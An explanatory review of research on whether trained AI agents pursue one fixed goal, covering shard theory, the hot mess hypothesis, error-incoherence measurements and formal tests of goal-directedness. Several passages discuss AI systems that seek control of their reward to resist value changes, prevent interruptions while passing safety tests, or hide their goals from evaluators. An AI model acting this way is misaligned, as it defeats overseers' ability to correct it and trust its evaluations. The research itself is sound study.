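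The simplest shards are close to reflexes. David Udell's *Shard Theory* (2022) describes a small child who reaches for bright red discs because they have turned out to be lollipops. If the child happens to cry and a lollipop comes within reach, the reward strengthens both the crying and the reaching. The child can then use the two behaviours in sequence, which works in more situations than reaching alone.

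Pope and Turner think that planning grows out of such sequences. The child's brain also learns to predict what it will see and feel, which gives it a model of its surroundings. Suppose this model places some juice behind the child. If the child happens to turn round, the older rule about grabbing visible juice takes over, and the reward makes the child more likely to turn round whenever the model places juice behind it. After many such steps, the child has a crude planner that several shards can influence. One shard makes the child more likely to choose plans that lead to juice, and another does the same for plans that lead to a friendly adult. Pope and Turner call this *bidding*. A child who kept turning back and forth would reach neither, so learning should remove most such dithering.

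Despite this metaphor, they do not think of shards as little agents, and they guess that most shards optimise only in the sense that a bacterium or a thermostat does. Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who has summarised the theory, contrasts it with models of the mind as a committee of rational subagents. A shard need not do its own planning and may be inactive nearly all the time.

The theory's supporters hope that trainers could reliably shape an agent's values by choosing when to give rewards. Chan also finds this hard to reconcile with the theory's implication that an agent's final values depend heavily on the order of its experiences. If small differences early in training have large effects, trainers would have to predict those effects to control the outcome, and Chan doubts that they could in practice. He points to small networks that learned the same arithmetic task from the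 same data but reached different internal solutions when their random seeds differed.

The evidence from humans is also mixed. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller objects that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to explain if reinforcement forms them. Artificial networks usually start from random weights, so his objection applies less to them, but it weakens the human analogy that inspired the theory.

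### Doubts about a single fixed goal

Shard theory's clearest rival is the view that training produces wrapper-minds, which are agents with one fixed goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* (2022), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asks why training would produce them. An agent with the goal of making paperclips still needs chess-playing ability to win at chess, and that ability could serve many other goals.

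Long chains of reasoning don't require a wrapper either. A person can reason that a good move could win a chess game, that the game could win a tournament, and that the prize money could pay for a car to fetch milk, without deriving everything they do from one goal. Humans also became far more capable than other apes without fixed goals. An eight-year-old who loves spaceships may study astronautical engineering at eighteen and theoretical physics at thirty, and may welcome each change. A wrapper-mind whose goal was the child's idea of a spaceship would keep pursuing it even after understanding how confused it was.

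An agent with a fixed goal would try to protect it, as defenders of wrapper-minds say, but nostalgebraist points out that this doesn't explain how the agent came to have a fixed goal. The game-playing program AlphaZero searches for winning moves, but its designers built that search around the network, and the network plays well without the search.

*Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023) goes further and suggests that strong goal-directedness may be at odds with the nature of general intelligence, since neither humans nor other animals are strongly goal-directed. This is weak evidence about AI, because evolution and gradient-based training are very different processes. Defenders of wrapper-minds can also answer that a human has one complicated goal and discovers its content gradually. But no change of goal could count against this claim if every change can be treated as a discovery about a hidden,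 permanent goal.

### How a maximiser's record can hide a cycle

An agent made of rules can behave exactly like a maximiser during training. Suppose an agent is rewarded for taking the redder of two objects. Object A is one step away with a redness of 1, B is two steps away with a redness of 2, and C is three steps away with a redness of 3. The agent takes the nearer object if the distances differ by more than one step, and otherwise takes the redder one. Its training includes only the pairs A–B and B–C, so during training it always takes the redder object.

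| Pair | Difference in distance | What decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (training) | 1 step | Redness | B |
| B–C (training) | 1 step | Redness | C |
| A–C (new) | 2 steps | Nearness | A |

The agent earns full reward in training, and an observer would naturally conclude that it maximises redness. Yet it chooses A over C, where a redness maximiser would choose C. Its choices form a cycle, so no utility function over the objects fits all three choices, and a trader could use the cycle as a money pump.

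The cycle arises because the difference in distance determines which cue the agent uses, so no object has a score of its own. An agent can use both cues without cycling. If it scored each object by its redness minus half its distance, A would score 0.5, B 1 and C 1.5, and it would choose C over both of the others. Any rule that gives each object its own score and always picks the highest avoids cycles.

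The agent might have learned to prefer nearer objects earlier, when long walks reduced its reward. Training on A–B and B–C would never correct that rule, because the distances in those pairs never differ enough to trigger it. With ten objects arranged in the same way, there would be 45 pairs. An agent trained only on the nine pairs of neighbours would take the redder object in all nine and the nearer object in the other 36. An observer who expected it to maximise redness would be wrong about all 36 of those choices.

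The example shows that such a cycle is possible, but not that training often produces one. If the trainer had included the choice between A and C, the agent would have lost reward by taking A, and training could have corrected the rule. Brown and Young's maze agents, for example, were roughly coherent even with unfamiliar objects.

### Behaviour after a shift

If trained agents are bundles of heuristics, they should follow familiar cues even when those cues no longer lead to anything useful. A mouse with a rule about brightness might run towards the lamp's reflection in a mirror. If it learned different rules in rooms with different wall colours, its destination should also vary with wall colour. A reply posted under *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals* describes the goals of a learning system as closer to a continuous distribution than to a single target, with the distribution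 depending strongly on the situation and changing as the system meets new ones.

Competence should break down where no rule applies or where equally strong rules conflict. If the cheese and the lamp had given the small mouse network equally strong signals, its two weights would have stayed equal throughout training. It would have become nearly perfect in the training rooms, but it would have chosen at random when the cheese and lamp were on opposite sides.

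However, these predictions are vague until someone specifies which rules the agent has. Anyone can explain a surprising choice afterwards by adding a rule to cover it, just as anyone can write a utility function that fits it. Turner has acknowledged that shard theory rules out few sets of values, because different reinforcement histories could produce very different values. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* argues that shard theory is not yet a theory of how reinforcement-learning agents form values, because it makes too few concrete and formal predictions. A fair test would be to infer an agent's rules from its training or its network, then check whether they predict its choices in new situations better than a simple utility function does.

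### Whether the heuristics merge into one goal

Separate rules can together produce coherent behaviour. Suppose a room has a heater that switches on below 19 degrees and a cooler that switches on above 21. Neither device represents a target temperature, but we can predict what they do by assuming that they keep the room at about 20 degrees. Similarly, training might give an agent a rule to check whether a trade would undo an earlier one. So, on the predictive reading, finding many contextual influences inside an agent would not show that it fails to maximise a utility function.

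Critics of shard theory are right about this, but the coherence may hold only in situations the rules cover. If the heater failed on a cold day, an agent that wanted a warm room would look for another way to heat it, whereas the cooler would do nothing.

Turner himself expects a wide range of shard-based agents to become expected-utility maximisers eventually. He imagines an agent that cares about dogs and diamonds but daydreams about dogs at work, and so ends up with fewer of both. Suppose such an agent has one free hour in the morning and another in the afternoon. A dog walk takes an hour, and an hour of mining yields three diamonds in the morning but one in the afternoon. If seeing the dog at breakfast always prompts a walk, the agent gets one walk and one diamond. If it moved the walk to the afternoon, it would still get one walk, but three diamonds.

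An agent that could notice this and change its habits would have good reason to do so. The better timetable is also what a utility maximiser would choose if it valued a walk at between one and three diamonds. Many such changes would push the agent towards a consistent exchange rate between walks and diamonds, which is what a utility function over them provides. Turner thinks the agent would treat such a function as a tool for serving its existing concerns, and would reject one that would foreseeably serve them badly. Critics reply that simple shards might choose badly, or that competition might force agents to become stronger optimisers before they could choose well.

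Another possibility is that one shard displaces the rest. As Chan explains, a person's concern for health might lead them to avoid sweet shops. The habit of buying sweets would then never be active, so it would never be rewarded again. In a toy model with two shards, the agent follows each shard with probability proportional to $e^z$, where $z$ is the shard's strength. If both strengths start at 0 and one rises to 3, that shard's share of decisions rises from 50% to 95%. If it rises to 5, the share is over 99%.

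The toy model assumes that the weaker shard never earns any more reward. Whether this holds depends on how well the stronger shard controls what the agent encounters. Avoiding a situation may also leave the old habit intact, so if a distribution shift brings the person to a sweet shop, they may still buy sweets.

Even an agent that reconciles its shards may not do so for every situation. Turner expects it to focus on the situations it is likely to meet, since working out a policy for very strange ones would waste effort. It could then behave like a utility maximiser in familiar situations and fall back on separate heuristics in others.

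### The gap between heuristics and rational agents

In *ricraz's Shortform* (2024), Richard Ngo objects that shard theory is not really a theory or even a hypothesis. He thinks it mostly restates a common assumption among machine-learning researchers that neural networks are sets of heuristics. He is more interested in how rational agents emerge from those heuristics. He suggests that heuristics combine into larger units, which combine in turn, becoming more goal-directed at each level. For example, someone who begins with separate habits of caring about other people might eventually become a utilitarian who tries to maximise everyone's welfare.

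A reply to Ngo argues more specifically that shard theory does little to explain how rules such as "if a diamond is near, go to it" become shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate with one another. The theory therefore still has to explain, for each shard, how a bag of heuristics becomes a rational agent.

Turner denies that he was only restating the usual assumption. He takes that assumption to be about shallow statistical functions, whereas shard theory is about rules that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. But he concedes that the theory has a substantial gap, and says he stopped developing it partly because he hadn't confirmed that real systems form several shards for different situations. He later found evidence of this in a maze-solving network.

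Chan adds that nobody has given a precise definition of a shard or a procedure for finding one in a network. Without these, evidence that a network contains several goals supports the general idea of context-dependent influences much more than it supports Pope and Turner's account of how shards form and bid.

### Dangerous behaviour without an overall goal

A bundle of heuristics can still be dangerous. Getting money or access to more computers and preventing interruptions all help with many tasks. If training rewarded such actions often enough, an agent could acquire general rules for taking them without having any overall goal. In a note to *Reward is not the optimization target*, Pope says that an AI that didn't seek reward would probably still want control of the reward button, to stop people from using it to change its values in ways it wouldn't endorse.

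In nostalgebraist's view, agents without a fixed goal would be less dangerous than wrapper-minds, because they might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as humans are. But nostalgebraist expects that they could still replace humans as the dominant species, and the commenter who replied to the same essay doubts that people could persuade an agent much smarter than themselves. Context-dependence would also make dangerous rules harder to find. An agent that prevents interruptions only in situations like those where doing so earned it reward could pass every safety test that leaves out such situations.

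## The view that failures off the training distribution will follow no goal

Some researchers expect most failures of capable AI to be irregular. The agent would do one thing on its first attempt and something else on its second, and no goal would explain both. By contrast, a mouse that always runs to the lamp when the lamp and the cheese are apart fails in a regular way, as does a mouse that follows one rule in white rooms and another in grey.

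### The hot mess hypothesis

The machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein (2023) proposed this view in a blog post about the risk from superintelligent machines. His "hot mess theory" is that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He doubts the usual assumption in arguments for that risk, that a very intelligent machine would be *supercoherent*, meaning much more consistent in pursuing a goal than any person or institution. Humans seem to be the most intelligent animals, yet they sabotage their own plans and change their objectives. When the language models of the time misbehaved, they were almost never pursuing a clear alternative goal, and a different phrasing or random seed could change what they did. He also argues that acting only to maximise a utility function is a very strong constraint, which becomes harder to meet as a system grows more complex.

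He tested the idea on a small group of acquaintances with research experience in neuroscience, machine learning or both. Four of them listed 60 entities, including machine-learning models, animals, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence and six ranked them by coherence. Nobody did both rankings, and he didn't tell them the hypothesis. Entities that ranked higher for intelligence ranked lower for coherence, and this held among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models.

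Sohl-Dickstein calls this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have been judging different things. He suggests that a crow might be as coherent as a sea anemone and seem less so only because people understand fewer of its actions. His instructions also described coherence in several ways, including how well one fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter under RobertM's *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that an agent can fit the second description without fitting the first, since it may pursue many unrelated goals without undermining itself.

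Even if the trend is real, it may not be reassuring. Sohl-Dickstein allows that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. By that measure, an agent that applies 30% of a capability of 100 is more effective than one that applies 80% of a capability of 10, with a score of 30 against 8. Jakub therefore argues, in *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, that we should ask how much a system influences its surroundings instead of how coherent it is.

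### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with a measurement. Sohl-Dickstein is one of the five researchers. They give a model the same task many times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the total error that comes from variance:

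$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}(q_i)}{\sum_i \text{Error}(q_i)}$$

where the sums run over all the questions $q_i$. It is 0 if the model makes exactly the same mistakes every time, and it approaches 1 as the consistent part of the error disappears.

Several formulas fit this scheme. The easiest to work through by hand is the Brier score, which treats an answer to a multiple-choice question as a list of numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others. If $y$ is the correct list, $f$ is the model's list on one attempt and $\bar f$ is the average of its lists, then

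$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y-f\rVert^2}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{\lVert y-\bar f\rVert^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar f-f\rVert^2}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose three models answer the same ten questions many times. Each question has four options, and each model is wrong on 40% of its attempts. A wrong answer has an error of 2, because it has a 0 where there should be a 1 and a 1 where there should be a 0. All three models therefore have an average error of 0.8.

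| How the model behaves | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right on six questions; always picks the same wrong option on each of the other four | 0.80 | 0 | 0% |
| Right on 60% of attempts at every question; otherwise always picks the same wrong option | 0.32 | 0.48 | 60% |
| Right on 60% of attempts at every question; otherwise picks each of the three wrong options equally often | 0.21 | 0.59 | 73% |

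For the second model, the average answer to each question is 0.6 for the correct option and 0.4 for the wrong one. Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32, which leaves 0.48 for variance. This model makes only one kind of mistake on each question, but most of its error counts as variance because it doesn't make that mistake every time.

When a model's answers to a question are split between the right option and a single wrong one, its error-incoherence on that question equals the proportion of attempts it gets right. If it improves from 40% right to 60% right, its error-incoherence rises from 40% to 60%, even though its answers are just as divided as before.

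### The models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. All of these models can write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. They answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, which tests scientific reasoning, and MMLU, which tests general knowledge. They also tried to fix 500 software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark and answered questions about safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected.

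The researchers usually sampled at least 30 attempts at each question. For GPQA and MMLU, they used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three attempts for each set, so the variance on those benchmarks includes sensitivity to the examples as well as random sampling. For SWE-bench, they recorded which software tests each attempted fix passed. They also asked the safety questions without answer options and measured how widely the replies differed in meaning. These questions had no single correct answer to compare the replies with, so this test measured only variance.

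In a separate experiment, they trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that takes repeated steps towards the lowest point of a function. The function had four variables and was shaped like a stretched bowl. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and learned to predict the optimiser's next step from 20,000 example paths. Each network then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. The networks always chose their most probable output, so variance here came from differences between starting points, not from random sampling.

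### Longer reasoning and larger models

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions, and Hägele and colleagues call this their most robust finding. Models tend to reason for longer on harder questions, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were much more incoherent.

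*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. A short chain of reasoning might plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long chain could be made to support any of them, in which case the pattern would reflect the questions rather than the models. In the experiment with reasoning budgets, allowing models to think for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. This also gives some reason to doubt that length itself causes the incoherence, and an unusually long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is already struggling.

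The results for model size were mixed. Hägele and colleagues grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. As the models grew, their errors became less incoherent on the easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the researchers describe the latter trend as noisy. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar pattern, while Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest MMLU questions. Reasoning length predicted incoherence much better than model size did.

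In the imitation experiment, larger networks ended closer to the bottom of the bowl, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably.

Averaging several answers made errors less incoherent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For the second model in the table, averaging groups of four would cut the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and error-incoherence from 60% to 27%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this, because it can't undo its first attempt and try again. The researchers expect variance to build up over a long series of actions unless something corrects it.

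### Whether inconsistent errors mean there is no goal

Hägele and colleagues infer that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, its failures will probably not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. Their measure cannot establish this, because an agent with a stable goal can still make inconsistent errors. Suppose a mouse wants cheese but, under an unfamiliar coloured light, finds the correct side on only 60% of trials. Its error-incoherence is 60%, the same as that of a mouse that wants nothing and happens to turn towards the cheese 60% of the time. Similarly, the behaviour of the larger networks in the imitation experiment is best explained by the right objective and unreliable steps towards it.

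Consistent errors don't establish a single goal either. Error-incoherence compares attempts at the same question, so it doesn't measure whether answers to different questions serve the same goal. A mouse that always goes to the lamp scores 0, and so does one that always goes to the cheese in white rooms and to the lamp in grey ones. The measure therefore can't distinguish goal misgeneralisation from a bundle of heuristics.

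The benchmarks also lacked the kind of distribution shift that separates a proxy goal from the intended one. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into failure to meet the training objective and the difference between that objective and what the designers intended. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it would dominate in very capable models if the training objective were badly specified.

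The two-weight mouse network described earlier has an error-incoherence equal to its success rate, so with the same weights its error-incoherence is 99.3% in the training rooms but only about 5% when the lamp and the cheese are on opposite sides. An experimenter who measured the network only in the training rooms would expect its failures to be random, and would be wrong about nearly all of them after the shift.

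### Criticism and the researchers' reply

RobertM objects that the paper's definition of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary meaning of the word. A model that almost never errs could score close to 1 for incoherence if its few errors were inconsistent, while a broken model that gave the same answer to everything would score 0. RobertM also thinks the paper emphasises the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, even though most of its experiments showed no change or the reverse. He argues that the small networks' bias in the imitation experiment came from a lack of ability and so is poor evidence about agents with the wrong goal.

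One of the researchers replied that "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The researcher accepted that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and promised revisions. The current paper uses "error-incoherence", and the blog post by Hägele and colleagues describes its relationship with model intelligence as inconsistent. The paper still concludes that when advanced AI fails, it will probably not be pursuing a stable goal.

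A commenter who defended the paper gave a better argument for its relevance than the paper does. An agent that was good at planning but had the wrong goal would usually find the same best action each time, so its failures should be consistent. If it picked a new goal at random on each attempt, it might also switch goals partway through a long task and achieve little. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that an agent is not competently pursuing a wrong goal. RobertM answered that an agent hiding its goal could look friendly and incoherent while anyone was measuring it. On a science test, such an agent might try its best, and its errors would show only which questions it found hard.

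Another commenter noted that acting at random is sometimes the best strategy. In rock, paper, scissors, a player who chooses among the three moves at random with equal probability can't be exploited. The player's moves will vary from game to game even though the aim is always to win.

Hägele and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect incoherence. They describe language models as dynamical systems, whose states change step by step, and point out that only a vanishingly small fraction of such systems optimise a fixed objective. RobertM quotes the language model Claude Opus 4.5's reply that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare. Training doesn't pick systems at random, so the rarity of a kind of system is little evidence of whether training will produce it.

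The post *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* separates three causes of harmful actions. An agent may lose track of important information over a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and still choose badly because its values are wrong. Only the third is a failure of values. The post proposes repeating failed tasks, first with the important information restated just before the decision, then with a prompt to look for more information. If most failures disappear, the agent's values were probably sound. The post predicts this result but reports no experiment.

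### Evidence from newer models

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the original data in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend with model size. They also found cases in which Hägele and colleagues' measure gave counterintuitive results.

The formula behind the paper's main figures shows how that can happen. It uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, and replaces probabilities of zero with about $10^{-12}$ to avoid infinite values. If a model picks a single option each time, either the right one or the same wrong one, improving from 40% right to 60% right raises its error-incoherence from 67% to more than 99.9%. Once the right answer is the most common one, nearly all the remaining error counts as variance.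 Hägele and colleagues report that their other formulas gave qualitatively similar results, but error-incoherence also rises in this example under the Brier version.

Graham and colleagues then tested 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including Claude Fable 5. They wrote 175 questions that were meant to have one clear reading and an answer that mattered, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. Each model answered every question 20 times, and another language model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. On average, the models gave the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, 71% to 94% of questions produced a single position. Developers had probably trained the models to give particular answers to these questions, so the result doesn't show how the models fail on hard or unfamiliar tasks. It also measures how consistent their answers are,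 not whether their preferences become more coherent with scale.

Studies of newer agents have found both consistent and inconsistent failures. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) covers 8,000 runs of four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When an agent took at most two different sequences of actions across repeated runs of a task, it was right 82–87% of the time, compared with 41–65% when it took four or more. Some agents, however, repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), which covers 11 model families, found that agents tended to follow a consistent wrong path on tasks they always failed. On tasks they sometimes completed, they were more likely to drift away from the methods that usually worked.

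Graham and colleagues' clearest evidence of a "hot mess" comes from models that had extra training on narrow data. One, a version of GPT-4.1 trained to write code with security flaws, gave five incompatible accounts of itself when asked 20 times who it was, while the original GPT-4.1 always gave the same account. Another version, trained on harmless facts that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler. But it was equally likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?", which suggests it had learned to mention him in many contexts without adopting a consistent persona.

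These questions were far from the narrow data, so they come closer to a distribution shift than the benchmarks do. Some of the inconsistency may reflect lost ability, since training on insecure code cut accuracy on a school mathematics test from 94% to 78%. The Hitler model lost no accuracy on that test, so lost ability cannot be the whole explanation. The narrowness of the training may matter more. Graham and colleagues also trained models on economics answers with a political slant and found, in a small number of trials, that mixing in ordinary data made the models as consistent as the original GPT-4.1.

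## How to test whether one utility function explains an agent's behaviour

The three views lead to different predictions about what an experimenter would observe, and the table compares these predictions on five tests. Supporters of the views have not made all of these predictions themselves, and some follow from their arguments.

| Test | Agents are utility maximisers | Agents are bundles of heuristics | Failures follow no goal |
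|---|---|---|---|
| Choices in new environments | One simple function, perhaps of a proxy, predicts them | Familiar cues predict them, and the cue that matters varies | They differ between repeated attempts |
| Transitivity | Few cycles, even among unfamiliar options | Cycles recur wherever different cues decide different pairs | Cycles are common but rarely recur |
| Response to changed context | No change unless the context affects the outcomes | A regular change, the same whenever the context returns | An irregular change |
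| Internal representations | Possible outcomes, with values that the network compares | Separate links from cues to actions, active in different contexts | No definite prediction; the network may represent a goal but pursue it unreliably |
| Effect of scale | Choices fit one function more closely | Disputed; the heuristics may or may not merge | Errors on hard tasks become less consistent |

An agent that tosses a coin to choose between each pair of three objects will produce a cycle 25% of the time, because two of the eight possible results are cycles. The experimenter should compare the tested agent's rate of cycles with that figure. The experimenter also has to offer each pair several times, because a single cycle could come from a rule or from chance. The test in the row on internal representations applies only to the mechanistic reading.

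### Fitting some choices and predicting others

The basic method is to fit a utility function to an agent's choices in some situations and use it to predict choices in others. The experimenter lists the candidate functions beforehand, adjusts any numbers they leave open, such as the penalty for each step, to fit the first set of choices, and then keeps those numbers fixed. The second set should include situations where the candidates predict different choices. Researchers have applied versions of this method to maze agents and to the stated preferences of language models.

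Even an agent with a stable goal makes mistakes, so each candidate needs a model of error. The usual one is *Boltzmann-rational choice*, in which better options are more likely but not certain:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta\,EU(a,s)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta\,EU(a',s)}}$$

Here $EU(a,s)$ is the expected utility of option $a$ in situation $s$, the sum covers all the options, and $\beta$ is the rationality parameter. At $\beta = 0$ the agent chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the best option more reliably. Suppose the mouse gets a utility of 1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. If $\beta$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69, the exponentials are 2 and 0.5, so the mouse goes to the cheese with probability 2/2.5, or 80%. The model predicts fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so with utilities of 2 and −2 the same $\beta$ gives 94%.

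The Boltzmann policy is the most random of all the policies that achieve a given expected utility in a single choice, so using it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond its goal and level of competence.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues use this model to define *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, which scores how much better a utility function predicts an agent than random guessing does. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, the score is

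$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right]$$

where $a_t$ is the agent's choice at step $t$ and $n_t$ is the number of options it had. The first logarithm is high when the hypothesis gave a high probability to what the agent actually did. The second is what a uniform guess would have scored. The expectation averages over the agent's own behaviour, and the maximum selects the $\beta$ that fits best. For a series of choices, $\pi_\beta$ also takes account of the value of later choices and the randomness in them.

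With a single choice between left and right, the best $\beta$ makes the predicted success rate equal the actual one. If the mouse goes to the cheese on a fraction $r$ of trials, whichever side it is on, the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{MEG} = \log 2 + r\log r + (1-r)\log(1-r)$$

A mouse that goes to the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.693 − 0.179 − 0.322, or about 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that goes there half the time scores 0. Multiplying the utilities by ten doesn't change the score, because a smaller $\beta$ cancels it out.

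### The mouse when cheese and light come apart

Suppose three mice have mastered the training rooms. One seeks cheese, one follows light, and the third goes to the cheese in small rooms and to the lamp in large ones. In these rooms, every mouse reaches both the cheese and the lamp on every trial, so all three score 0.69 for the cheese and 0.69 for the lamp.

The experimenter now chooses the sides for the cheese and the lamp independently, so they are on the same side in half the trials, and uses small and large rooms equally often. The cheese-seeker reaches the cheese every time but reaches the lamp only when it is on the same side, so it scores 0.69 for cheese and 0 for light. The light-follower scores 0 for cheese and 0.69 for light. The mouse that switches reaches the cheese in all the small rooms and half the large ones, so $r$ = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Its score for cheese is 0.693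 − 0.216 − 0.347, or about 0.13, and its score for light is the same.

| Mouse | Cheese | Light | Cheese in small rooms, light in large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three, in training | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Seeks cheese, in the new rooms | 0.69 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Follows light, in the new rooms | 0 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| Switches with room size, in the new rooms | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.69 |

The switching mouse is a perfect maximiser if the utility function can depend on room size, but barely better than random if it can depend only on cheese or only on light. Whether the mouse maximises a simple utility function therefore depends on what counts as simple. Low scores for two separate goals also don't rule out a combination of them. A function that values cheese and light equally predicts this mouse's behaviour perfectly when they are together and at chance when they are apart, which gives a score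 of 0.35.

MEG has a drawback for studying distribution shifts because it fits a new $\beta$ to whatever behaviour it scores. It therefore measures how well a function describes the new choices, whereas the method above measures how well a function already fitted in training predicts them. Suppose each mouse randomly goes the wrong way on 5% of trials. Both "seeks cheese" and "follows light" then fit the training choices with a predicted success rate of 95% and a score of 0.49. If the experimenter keeps that 95% fixed in the new rooms, the cheese-seeker still scores 0.49 for cheese but −0.83 for light, which is much worse than guessing. The switching mouse scores −0.17 for each, whereas MEG would give it 0.10. Fixing $\beta$ makes the test stricter because confident predictions that turn out wrong lower a hypothesis's score.

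### Paying for a more complicated utility function

Shah objected that any behaviour fits some utility function. MacDermott and colleagues mention two ways to exclude functions contrived to fit. One is to let utilities depend only on chosen features of the outcome, such as whether the mouse got the cheese, and not on the agent's actions. The other is to penalise complicated functions.

The penalty for a longer description can be measured in bits. A score of 0.69, or $\log 2$, is one bit of evidence per trial. For the switching mouse, the function that mentions room size scores one bit per trial, while the best function that ignores room size, which values cheese and light equally, scores half a bit. If mentioning room size makes the description ten bits longer, the extra accuracy offsets the added length after 20 trials. A function that lists what the mouse did on each trial never offsets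 its length, because each new entry adds at least one bit to the description and at most one bit of evidence. The penalty therefore excludes the contrived functions behind Shah's objection but allows a few useful exceptions. It still depends on the language of description, since mentioning room size takes more bits in a language with no word for it.

### Comparing goals with fixed rules

MEG compares a goal with random guessing. A harder test is to compare it with a fixed rule, which might predict the agent just as well. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an "agent", best described by a goal, as opposed to a "device", best described by a rule:

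$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

$M_g$ is the probability of the observed actions under a weighted mixture of goals, and $M_d$ is their probability under a weighted mixture of rules. The formula assumes that the system was equally likely to be goal-directed or rule-following before any actions were observed.

One test compared goals with rules as explanations for the path of a triangle that an experimenter moved round a grid with four coloured balloons. A goal meant reaching one of the balloons, with a fixed chance of a wrong move whatever was at stake, which is a simpler model of error than Boltzmann's. A rule chose the next move based on the last move and whatever was in front of the triangle. Rules explained the path better when the triangle ran in circles or turned at each wall. A goal explained it better when the triangle went straight to a balloon,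 and even when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

On another path, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Rules explained this much better than any fixed goal. Orseau and colleagues then allowed the goal to change, with a small penalty for each change. This reversed the result, giving odds of hundreds of trillions to one in favour of an agent. An agent in their sense can therefore have several goals, one after another. A test that allows such changes would probably classify many bundles of heuristics as agents, without showing whether one utility function explained them.

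In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that comparing descriptions of actual behaviour can make a lucky result look purposeful. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but its size would not change if the pipe were wider. They define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently.

In one example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right but slides the other way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gives the mouse a 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% chance of getting the cheese, against 30% for choosing left. If the experimenter makes the ice slippery enough that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time, the two probabilities swap. Once the mouse has learned about the change, it should switch to choosing left if it was choosing right to get cheese, but not if it simply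 had a habit of going right.

By this standard, a trained network with frozen weights is generally not an agent, because it cannot adapt without more training. Kenton and colleagues apply the term to the network together with its training process, so their definition is awkward for asking what a finished policy will do after a shift. MacDermott and colleagues note that the test also depends on which variables the experimenter labels as the workings of the environment, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. But they suggest that observing how behaviour responds when those workings change could help to separate true goals from spurious ones that are only correlated with them in training. It may therefore be best to combine the two approaches by scoring candidate goals with a measure like MEG while changing what the agent's actions do.

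Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* describes a measure that requires no list of candidate goals. The measure is how much more likely a policy is to arise from picking a random reward function and finding a near-optimal policy for it than from picking a policy at random. A classifier trained on examples of both kinds of policy estimates this ratio. If it gives a probability of 0.8 that a policy came from a reward function, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

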